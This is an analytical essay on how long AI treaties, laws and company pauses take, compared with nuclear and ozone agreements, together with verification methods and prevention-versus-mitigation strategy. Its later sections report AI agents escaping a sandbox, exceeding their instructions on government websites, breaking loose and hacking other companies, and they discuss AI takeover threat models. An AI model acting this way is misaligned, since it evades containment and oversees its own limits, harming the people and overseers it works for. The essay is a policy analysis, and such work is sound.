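In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of production, starting with the uranium mines, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and controls afterwards. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December, and its Security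 Council veto meant the plan went no further. It tested its own bomb in August 1949. The chance to prevent a nuclear arms race had lasted just over three years from Baruch's speech, and the two sides spent much of that time arguing about whether controls or disarmament should come first.

Four later efforts did produce binding rules.

| Agreement | First warning or proposal | Talks open, or bill appears | Text agreed | In force | Years in all |
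|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | March 1954 | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9.6 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11.4 |
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 14.5 |
| EU AI Act | February 2020 | April 2021 | December 2023 | August 2024 | 4.5 |

The choice of starting date is partly a matter of judgement. The table counts the test ban from an American hydrogen bomb test that covered a Japanese fishing boat in fallout, and the Montreal Protocol from the paper in which Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that common refrigerants and aerosol gases could destroy the ozone layer. It counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty from an Irish proposal at the United Nations, and the AI Act from the European Commission's white paper, though people had been asking for AI rules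 before that.

About 25 of the 40 years in the last column passed before formal talks opened or a bill appeared, while governments were deciding whether they had a problem worth negotiating about. Negotiating took about 11 years, and bringing the agreed text into force took about 4.

Talks on a nuclear test ban stalled over inspections. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the negotiators agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests and finished the text in under two weeks. Underground testing continued for decades.

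Ozone negotiators moved even faster once they started. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and only a few companies made the chemicals responsible. The largest of them, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the substitutes. The first version of the protocol required a cut of only about half, but it let the parties tighten the limits later without negotiating a new treaty, and they soon tightened them. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

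The Non-Proliferation Treaty had the advantage that its two most powerful sponsors both gained from it, since neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. It also had inspectors already, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had opened in 1957, thirteen years before the treaty took effect.

The AI Act shows how long a law can take to apply after legislators pass it. ChatGPT appeared while they were still working on the text, so they had to add rules for general-purpose models. The first prohibitions applied in February 2025 and the duties for makers of general-purpose models that August. The main rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The process will have taken almost eight years by December 2027.

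Four cases are weak evidence for how long an AI treaty would take. If it were a random draw from the same population as these four, it would have a 20 per cent chance of taking longer than the Montreal Protocol and a 20 per cent chance of taking less time than the AI Act. But the four aren't a representative sample. They are famous agreements, and a list of famous agreements leaves out most of the talks that failed. None of them required the leading powers to stop building something that both thought might decide their rivalry. The Baruch Plan would have, and it failed. The four cases are better evidence about what makes talks quick (few producers, violations that are easy to see from outside, and enforcement that already exists) than about how many years to expect.

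### A forecast for a treaty on AI training

Two studies posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 forecast when the United States and China might reach a hypothetical safety agreement called CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial Intelligence Risks with Training Standards). Members would ban training runs likely to produce powerful misaligned systems, check compliance through chip records and inspections, and keep AI chips away from nonmember countries.

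The forecasts start from a "risk awareness moment", which *Risk Awareness Moments* defines as the point after which a group is so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. This worry can build slowly, without a single disaster to cause it. Governments may still fail to reach an agreement, or officials who understand the dangers may also see the benefits and decide to take the risk.

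The first study assumed that the public and the policy elites in both countries had reached that point, and that about ten full-time specialists were pushing hard for CHARTS. It then gave a 60 per cent chance that America and its allies would settle on terms among themselves, and a 70 per cent chance that serious negotiations with China would follow. Together these make about 40 per cent. To estimate how long such negotiations would take, it averaged five groups of past agreements:

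| Past agreements | Weight | Average years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key types of nuclear weapon | 20% | 3.9 |
| Inspection agreements between richer non-nuclear states and the atomic energy agency | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| The same, but on security and proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 |

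The weighted average is 4.5 years. The study shortened this to four, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight, mainly because frightened leaders would probably move faster. Without the row for inspection agreements, the average would be 3.3 years. That row also fits poorly with the others because it measures the time from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its inspection agreement took effect, while most of the others measure the time from the start of talks, or from a first written proposal, to a signature.

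The second study assessed whether that would leave enough time. It estimated a 44 per cent chance that a risk awareness moment was already under way among policy elites in the United States, a little over half in China, and a 60 per cent chance of one by 2026. It allowed another six to twelve months after signature to get oversight working. It also listed three ways CHARTS could become useless: AI might stop depending on large numbers of chips; misaligned AI might take over politically, probably within a year of transformative AI; or the economy might become too entangled with AI for anyone to restrain it, perhaps two years before transformative AI. It concluded that there was at least a 40 per cent chance of enough time. That figure is an overall judgement, and the study shows no calculation that combines the separate estimates.

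Its main timing assumption now looks outdated. The study took its dates from a review of forecasts with a median of 2045 for transformative AI, defined as AI that could push world economic growth above 20 per cent a year, and expressed scepticism about short timelines. Ord's median for a similar milestone is now 2038, and the AI Futures Project expects automated AI research next year.

The assumption of quick implementation also looks doubtful. The first study gave a 70 per cent chance that countries would be following CHARTS, at least informally, within six months of signing. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took two months from signature to force, but the Montreal Protocol took fifteen months, the Non-Proliferation Treaty twenty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose signatories had to set up an inspectorate, more than four years.

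The forecast of a risk awareness moment by 2026 has done better. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, and members of Congress have proposed banning superintelligence. Extreme measures are at least under discussion, though neither the US nor China has adopted one. If the moment came this autumn, the durations given in the studies would put a working CHARTS in 2031, about five years from now. The chance that the window stays open for five years is 80 per cent on Ord's numbers and 18 to 33 per cent on the forecast centred on 2027. Multiplying by the 40 per cent chance of serious negotiations gives the chance that CHARTS exists in time, which is about 32 per cent and 7 to 13 per cent respectively. Both figures are lower if entanglement closes the window two years early.

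These results are rough, but they suggest different obstacles. On Ord's numbers, the main one is that governments may never negotiate seriously, whereas on the shorter forecast they would probably finish too late even if they did.

### What inspectors could check today

*Verification* covers the technical and legal means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. The fullest public account for AI is a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible agreements by whether states could verify them now and whether they could after five years of serious effort. In its assessment, states could already verify an agreement to pool resources in a joint project, but could verify rules about what happens inside data centres only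 after the five years. By then, they could "maybe" verify agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies, while verification for AI-enabled weapons would still be limited.

Data centres are hard to monitor because a computation leaves little trace outside the building. Satellite images can show the cooling towers, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A rival's inspectors could find out by reading the data, but this would also expose trade secrets and perhaps military ones.

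Harack and colleagues describe a way round this:

1. As the data centre works, hardware produces *cryptographic commitments*, short strings that fix what the data were without revealing them.
2. The owner later copies the data into a neutral data centre that both countries have built and both guard. A computer there confirms that the data match the commitments, so the owner can't substitute an innocent set.
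3. Programs that both countries have inspected test whether the computation obeyed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

Inspectors would still have to check and keep monitoring the hardware in the original data centre, in case somebody added a machine that produced no commitments. The parts of this system are at very different stages of development.

| Means of checking | State in 2025 | Time needed |
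|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | In use | None |
| Human inspectors and access to staff | Familiar from other treaties | Comparatively short |
| Privacy features on existing AI chips | On some leading chips | Possibly a rapid rollout |
| New checking devices elsewhere in the data centre | Not yet built | Perhaps as little as several months |
| New mechanisms inside AI chips | Not yet designed | Several years after the design is ready |
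| A robust system for data-centre rules | Not available | A few years of serious effort |

New mechanisms inside chips take longest because the old chips stay in use. Even after both countries accepted a design, manufacturers would need several years to produce enough new chips to make up a meaningful share of the world's computing power. Neither country could be sure what else the other had hidden in the chip, because examining the whole structure of a finished chip destroys it. A device on the network cables avoids much of this delay and uncertainty because it can use older, simpler chips, which both sides could make together or test.

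The "several months" covers designing, building and deploying such devices under favourable conditions. Harack and colleagues say many questions about the cost and difficulty of using them at scale remain open, and the neutral data centre doesn't exist either. Scott Alexander's figure of one to two years for Plan A's monitoring equipment falls between the several months for a device and the few years for a complete system. The Oxford estimate is cautious in assuming that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips they need. But it is optimistic in counting only years of serious effort. Five such years starting today would end in December 2031.

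Governments that can't wait for monitoring devices inside chips could start with inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), the MIRI draft that would cap the size of training runs, starts by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Devices inside the chips would later reduce the number of visits. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half its rated speed, it would need two to four years to reach the draft's limit for a single training run, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. A hundred hidden clusters working together would be much faster, so the draft also relies on intelligence agencies, power records and whistleblowers to find chips.

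This is close to what the test-ban negotiators did, because it replaces a precise rule that people can't check yet with a crude one that they can check soon. It is more disruptive than the atmospheric ban was, because blunt inspection also interferes with harmless uses of AI. The draft's restrictions on research are harder to check, since an idea for a better algorithm can fit in a notebook.

An inspectorate can start work before its treaty takes effect. The atomic energy agency did, and so did the commission that states set up in 1996 to prepare for a complete ban on nuclear tests. The commission built a worldwide network of sensors, which detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although the test ban treaty has never entered into force.

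### How fast companies moved in 2026

OpenAI has stopped training twice this year. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its frontier training, weeks after the events that prompted it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported for TIME that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons from "the past several weeks": a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's highest threshold for dangerous hacking ability.

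The second pause followed in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, says that OpenAI halted training hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Whichever date is right, the decision to pause took days at most. The incidents dated from the summer, so OpenAI spent nearly all of the time before the pause finding out what its agents had done and deciding that it mattered.

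OpenAI used the pause to write rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers be required to document the risks before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The proposal is based on the *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that aviation and nuclear power already use, though OpenAI calls it an "aspirational north star" for AI. The same day, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it had become more persistent without becoming well enough behaved, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). By November, OpenAI had a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

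These lead times are very short, partly because OpenAI needed nobody else's agreement. It had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it judged for itself when that condition was met. A joint pause is harder. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman told staff in September about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, and said that agreement might be difficult. Both pauses that followed from these worries applied only to OpenAI, which expects to pause again. The company was also short enough of compute that month to stop taking new subscribers to its $200 plan, so a break in training may have been less of a sacrifice for it than for a rival with spare chips.

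Rivals have coordinated quickly on a different problem. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish and when. Both companies are moving their own systems to newer *post-quantum* standards, which rest on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027, though they had previously planned to finish several years from now. Three days before the announcement, the government had called on everybody to speed up the switch. Eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

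So within months, a danger nobody had announced at the start of the autumn led competitors and the government to a common position. (Outsiders can't say exactly how many months, because the companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries.) This was easier than a pause because no company loses its place in the race by replacing its encryption, and because the slow part was over. The American standards agency, NIST, feared that quantum computers would one day break the old encryption methods, so it asked cryptographers for new ones in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. NIST didn't know when that danger would arrive, but those eight years of work cut the lead time for a different danger to months. If it had waited for this year's discovery, companies would have had nothing to migrate to.

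### How fast governments moved

Governments have done less. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and if Congress does not pass it by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

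China can regulate quickly. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, four months after the draft was published. A general AI law has taken longer. The State Council put one on its legislative plan in 2023, and in November 2026 the country's economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That was quick, but the agreement was one sentence in a statement, it required neither side to give up anything it was known to want, and nobody has to verify it. The current dialogue could help prepare for a treaty, as IFP recommends, but most of the four years in the CHARTS forecast would still remain.

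The most ambitious public deadline is about to pass. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. That gave governments fifteen months. The AI Act, the fastest agreement in the table of histories, took almost four years to go from a white paper to an agreed text, even though it had a single legislature to write it. The call may still have been worth making, because recognition was the slowest stage in most of those histories and a deadline can speed it up.

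### Adding up the lead times

The records above give rough totals for three measures.

A single company's pause takes one to four months, nearly all of it recognition.

A national law can take about a year in an emergency, if it takes three months to recognise the danger, three to pass the law and six to hire and equip a regulator. Congress has moved faster, passing the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The nearest full example is the AI Act, although it is a European law rather than a national one. At its pace, the main rules take six and a half to eight years to apply.

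A hurried verified treaty would need two years of negotiation, the bottom of the range in the CHARTS study, and six months to take effect, with the equipment ready by then. An ordinary one might need one more year of recognition, four of negotiation, five to build a robust verification system and one to take effect. That adds up to eleven years if governments build the system after they sign, or six if they start building now, while recognition and negotiation are still under way.

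| Measure | Lead time | Slack if the window is 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses | 1–4 months | 8–11 months | Over 9 years | Over 29 years |
| Emergency national law | About 1 year | None | 9 years | 29 years |
| National law at the AI Act's pace | 6.5–8 years | −7 to −5.5 years | 2–3.5 years | 22–23.5 years |
| Hurried treaty | 2.5 years | −1.5 years | 7.5 years | 27.5 years |
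| Ordinary treaty, system built from today | 6 years | −5 years | 4 years | 24 years |
| Ordinary treaty, system built after signature | 11 years | −10 years | −1 year | 19 years |

With one year left, a company can still pause and a panicked legislature can just about pass a law, but a treaty is impossible without more time. OpenAI's second pause lasted eleven days. Every leading company would need about fifty pauses of that length to gain the extra year and a half that even a hurried treaty would require. Larger pauses would gain more time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a deal between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

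Given those intervals, a national pause could give Washington and Beijing six months to reach a simple interim deal, which could then give them two years to write a treaty. The nuclear powers similarly stopped testing when the test-ban talks opened in 1958, and they held off for almost three years without a treaty or inspections. The moratorium collapsed in September 1961, two years before the treaty. An interim deal on AI might also collapse, and an AI laboratory could make much more progress in the months that followed than a bomb designer could.

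A government that knew it had thirty years could reasonably wait, since every row would have at least nineteen years of slack, but no government knows this. On Ord's distribution, the six-year treaty has about a three in four chance of being ready in time, and the eleven-year treaty has slightly more than a one in two chance. On the forecast centred on 2027, the chances are roughly 16 to 30 per cent for the six-year treaty and 9 to 17 per cent for the eleven-year treaty. Starting work on verification before there is anything to sign therefore improves the odds considerably on either forecast.

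A state can do much of that work alone. Harack and colleagues recommend that states track AI chips and the machines that make them, develop their own tests for AI models, and keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that foreign inspectors could one day visit the centres without seeing that equipment.

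## Prevention or mitigation under short and long horizons

Inspectors and verification equipment are forms of prevention. The same money could instead pay for mitigation, such as vaccines, spare parts for power grids, backup systems for hospitals, or income for people whose jobs disappear. The better use depends on how much time is left to coordinate and whether people could recover from the harm.

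### Layers whose failures multiply

In 2020 Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, asked why most disasters never come close to killing everyone. They found three layers of defence. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from starting, *response* keeps it from becoming global, and *resilience* lets enough people survive and rebuild. Response and resilience are both forms of mitigation. If c is the chance that a danger gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience, the chance of extinction is

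p = c × g × e

The same calculation works for lesser harms and with two layers of protection. Suppose prevention has a 0.5 chance of failing, and mitigation then has a 0.8 chance of failing. The overall risk is 0.40. Halving either number reduces the risk to 0.20, so mitigation's higher failure rate is no reason to spend either more or less on it. Spending should depend on which number people can halve in the time left, and how much that would cost.

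Comparing prevention and mitigation by percentage points is misleading. Taking ten points off prevention's failure chance of 0.5 lowers the overall risk to 0.32, while taking ten points off mitigation's 0.8 lowers it only to 0.35. But the first cut removes a fifth of prevention's failure chance and the second only an eighth of mitigation's, so the first may well be harder to achieve.

A layer that is almost certain to fail is usually a poor place to spend money. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid. People can look for it, deflect it and store food, but once it hits, they can do little to keep the damage from spreading across the world. If every layer has a decent chance of working, the cheap improvements to any one of them soon run out, so a large budget should cover all three layers.

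The formula counts only extinction. Someone who also worries about disasters that kill a million people should give prevention more weight, since halving c also halves the number of those disasters, whereas a survival bunker would not help most of their victims. The model also treats the layers as independent, although travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, can slow research on a treatment.

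Lead times fit into the model easily. If a measure would halve one layer's failure chance, and has a chance q of being ready in time, the average risk in the example becomes 0.40 × (1 − q/2). With the chances worked out earlier for different lead times, that gives:

| Lead time of the measure | Risk on Ord's numbers | Risk on the forecast centred on 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.21 | 0.27–0.33 |
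| Five years | 0.24 | 0.33–0.36 |
| Ten years | 0.29 | 0.36–0.38 |

On Ord's numbers, a measure that takes one year to be ready must cut its layer's chance of failure by about 29 per cent to do as much good as one that takes ten years and halves it. On the forecast centred on 2027, a cut of about 15 per cent is enough. A modest improvement that is ready next winter can therefore do more good than an excellent one that arrives in 2036, whichever layer it belongs to. The deadlines in this table are for very powerful AI, but weaker systems can already help an attacker, so the deadline for some kinds of misuse may be much closer.

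### Why restrictions on access wear out

Most proposals for preventing misuse limit who can get hold of a capable model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner thinks such limits can delay the danger but cannot prevent it permanently.

Toner distinguishes two policy targets. A *frontier target* is the most advanced AI in the world at any given time. Training it takes enormous clusters of chips, so governments have only a few companies to watch. A *fixed-capability target* is a set level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Reaching that level is very expensive the first time and gets cheaper every year afterwards. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of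 land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell about 13-fold a year, four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing did. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 to run today would cost about $59 in two years ($10,000 / 13²).

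The same figure shows how much time a restriction buys. If it makes a capability k times as expensive for an attacker, and prices fall f-fold a year, the delay in years is

log k / log f

A rule that makes an attack ten times as expensive therefore delays it by about eleven months, and one that makes it a hundred times as expensive delays it by less than two years. The delay depends on how new the capability is. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year just after AI first reaches a level of performance, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The tenfold rule would delay an attack by about six months at the first rate and eighteen at the second.

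Other estimates of the decline are lower, such as the five- to tenfold a year in *The Price of Progress* (2025). If the cost fell fivefold a year, the $10,000 task would still cost $400 after two years, and the tenfold rule would gain seventeen months. A restriction would not last for decades under any of these estimates.

An attack costs more than answering test questions. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finished work also needs retries, checking and human approval, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. They probably protect some targets better than others. A hacker can let a model fail a thousand times against a copy of the victim's software, but anyone working with living organisms has to wait for each attempt and pay for it.

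To benefit from cheap AI, attackers also need a model that will do as they ask. Open models, which anyone can download, make such a model easier to get. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. When a model runs on the user's own machine, nobody else can see what the user asks it or make it refuse. For that reason, the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that safeguards modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer enough against chemical and biological misuse.

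Tabarrok (2026) is more reassuring, arguing in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that frontier models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance, so open models are less of a threat than they seem. Tabarrok seems to mean a threat to the leading companies' business, but the point also applies to security, where a defender who can afford the best model has an advantage. But this advantage is useless to defenders who don't keep their software updated, such as a water company whose last update was in 2019.

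### Using the buffer

Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes cheap and widely available. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They can make the buffer end later by delaying wide release, and start earlier by testing models well enough to see a capability coming. For example, if the buffer would have been 12 months, a tenfold price barrier adds 11 months and better tests give 6 months' warning, defenders get 29 months.

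In spring 2025, Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If it lasts a couple of years, it will end in 2027.

The buffer for hacking began about a year later. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack as well as a nation state. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, which was meant to get defences ready before attackers had anything comparable. The project is an example of Toner's strategy, and the response began a few weeks after the danger was discovered.

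Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a fuller account of what defenders can do with the time. They separate measures that change which AI exists, or who has it, from measures that reduce the harm once people have it. The second group can act at three points:

- *Avoidance* makes a harmful use harder or less attractive.
- *Defence* makes it less likely that the attempt succeeds.
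- *Remedy* limits the damage after it has succeeded.

Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal secret designs. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files (defence). It can also keep false designs on its servers, so that the thief's customers don't know which ones to trust (remedy). These measures don't depend on which model the criminal used, so they still work after that model becomes freely available.

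Adaptation also lets people keep more of the benefits of AI. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders medical students and vaccine researchers. Regulators also have more organisations to supervise as more of them can train capable models. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3.

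### The case for resilience and defensive technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the political case for this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They are responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. They concede that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because a criminal doesn't need to reorganise a firm before causing harm. But they argue that access controls would delay misuse by months at most, and that making them work would require a government to keep adding restrictions, from licences for every new model to limits on where researchers may travel.

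They prefer resilience because it has no single point of failure. One discovery that makes training cheap can undo a country's whole policy of keeping models scarce, but no single discovery would undo the defences that thousands of hospitals and utilities have improved for themselves. They also cite precedents, such as the American government's restrictions on exporting strong encryption, which it once treated as a weapon. The government gave up after losing in court, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

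The plan's proponents acknowledge its weakness. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, states and private firms to do many routine things well at the same time, and the US government has a poor record of that. They note that even measures supported by both sides of the AI debate, such as transparency rules and audits, have led to no concrete federal action. A country that can't manage ordinary policy may get neither resilience nor effective restrictions.

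Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a leading advocate of defensive technology, relies more on inventors. The 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* calls for speeding up technologies that favour defenders over attackers, such as clean indoor air, quick disease tests and software that is hard to break into. Buterin called the programme *d/acc*, with the d standing for "defence" and "decentralisation", among other things. It is attractive largely because nobody has to decide who may use AI. But in early 2025 Buterin added an emergency fallback in case the defences aren't ready, a way to cut the world's AI computing power by at least 90 per cent for a year or two.

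Smith doubts that safety discussions should centre on an intelligence explosion, and cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each step of AI progress takes more research spending than the last. This makes an explosion less likely. If Garicano and Imas are right, loss of control may be further off, but misuse is not, because people can do great harm with AI that never improves itself.

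That is a good reason to think that ruling out an intelligence explosion would not settle the safety question. But an explosion would matter a great deal for mitigation, because it would shorten every buffer at once. Toner expects adaptation to go badly if several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a possible loss of control all arrive within a few years.

### When there is no recovery

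Some people think this misses the main danger. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction. If so, there would be no chance to respond, learn and rebuild afterwards, so policy has to be aggressive enough to keep anyone from building one.

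The layered model explains why this belief leads to such different priorities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify a hostile AI, one of their examples, as an "agency" risk, in which something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Unlike a virus, an intelligent opponent can anticipate survival plans, such as bunkers, and act against them. If mitigation against such an opponent has a 0.98 chance of failing, and prevention a 0.5 chance, the risk is 0.49. A huge effort that cut mitigation's chance of failure to 0.95 would lower the risk only to about 0.48, while halving prevention's chance of failure would lower it to about 0.25.

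Even people who favour resilience against misuse rely on it less for risks such as AI takeover. Toner argues for adaptation buffers only as a defence against misuse, and is much less hopeful that adapting would work against AI takeover, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan would rather regulate the fully closed research loop than rely on resilience.

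Mitigation can still help with loss of control over weaker systems. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, were active on the internet by June and were hacking other companies in July. People were slow to regain control, but they succeeded because the agents weren't capable enough to stop them. Monitoring, shutdown switches and incident reports are worth having for such cases, and developers learn something from each one. These measures become less reliable as systems improve, so past recoveries are poor evidence about the first system that can prevent one.

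The numbers in the example are invented, and someone who thinks other AIs could contain a rogue one would put the chance that mitigation fails well below 98 per cent. This factual disagreement affects the budget more than most disagreements about dates do.

### A short window counts against both

Even a hurried treaty would take about two and a half years, so people who expect dangerous AI within two years often dismiss treaties. But hardening a society is slow for similar reasons. Companies now hope to switch to post-quantum encryption within months, but only because standards bodies had already spent eight years preparing. Covid-19 vaccination was one of the fastest defensive efforts in history. The first vaccine took about eleven months from published genome to authorisation, and drew on many years of earlier research. Ten months after that, more than half of the world's people had not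 received a dose.

In a two-year window, most of the measures that help already exist and only need to be used. Hospitals can test their offline backups, governments can buy masks, and laboratories can disconnect their most dangerous experiments from the internet. Unlike most quick measures, a pause also gives every slower measure more time. Prevention therefore has an advantage in a short window, even for someone who would rather rely on resilience.

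A long horizon doesn't settle the choice between prevention and mitigation either. Diplomats have more time to finish a treaty and institutions grow stronger, but the price of a given capability also falls, which weakens controls on who can use it.

### Four harms at two, ten and thirty years

The best measures depend on the harm as well as the horizon. Each column of this table assumes that the measures to its left are also in place, unless they no longer work.

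| Harm | Two years | Ten years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of biology | DNA-order screening, limits on risky models, stocks of protective equipment | Broad-spectrum vaccines and drugs, disease monitoring, clean indoor air | Permanent control of key materials, and defences that people keep renewing |
| Cyberattack | Early access for defenders, urgent repairs, offline backups | New control systems for grids, hospitals and water supplies | Routine renewal, with little reliance on keeping models scarce |
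| Job loss | Cash payments and longer unemployment insurance | Retraining, and taxes that depend less on wages | A public share in the income from AI |
| Loss of control | Secure laboratories, limits or a pause on frontier training | A verified treaty and much more alignment research | AI that people can safely control, since a ban may not hold |

**Misuse of biology.** Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, argue that biology calls for more prevention than computing does, because nobody can redesign the human body to resist every virus the way engineers can rewrite a vulnerable program. They therefore want vaccines, air cleaning and determined efforts to keep anyone from making a biological weapon.

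Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about restricting AI but support much the same measures in practice. A biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials without controlling any model. These controls should stay effective longer than limits on access to AI, because a cheaper model doesn't make a controlled material easier to buy.

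Researchers disagree about how much protection the practical difficulties give. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, warns that someone with a credible genetic design could turn it into a virus within weeks to months. Most designs would fail, but some could still succeed if there are a great many attempts. Sam Rodriques, to whom Esvelt was responding, considers talk of the end of the world badly miscalibrated and expects the benefits to medicine to be much larger than the harm. Experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress in at least one related forecast. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute study expected AI to match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test in 2030, but AI had done so by April 2025. However, that test measures knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

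Smith and Naam's most useful advice is to plan for the AI that will exist when the defences are finished. If a defence takes five years to build and prices fall only fivefold a year, AI assistance that costs $1 million today will cost $320 when the defence is ready. A defence designed around what amateurs can afford in 2026 would be out of date by then.

Early detection is one of the better investments at every horizon. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a quick response is most valuable when harm grows exponentially. If cases double every three days, noticing an outbreak nine days sooner means facing an eighth as many cases.

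Mitigation works comparatively well against cyberattacks, because people can usually repair computers and restore data. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain software flaws for years, and that anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Earlier transitions were still rough, and for a period 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

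Large technology companies will probably cope, but schools, small hospitals and local utilities may not, because someone has to install a repair after a flaw is found, sometimes on equipment that can't be switched off. Narayanan and Kapoor want public money for AI-assisted testing of these organisations' systems, and rewards for experts who report flaws in them. Over two years, the money is best spent on the most exposed systems and on plans for running without computers. Over ten years, operators can also replace the equipment.

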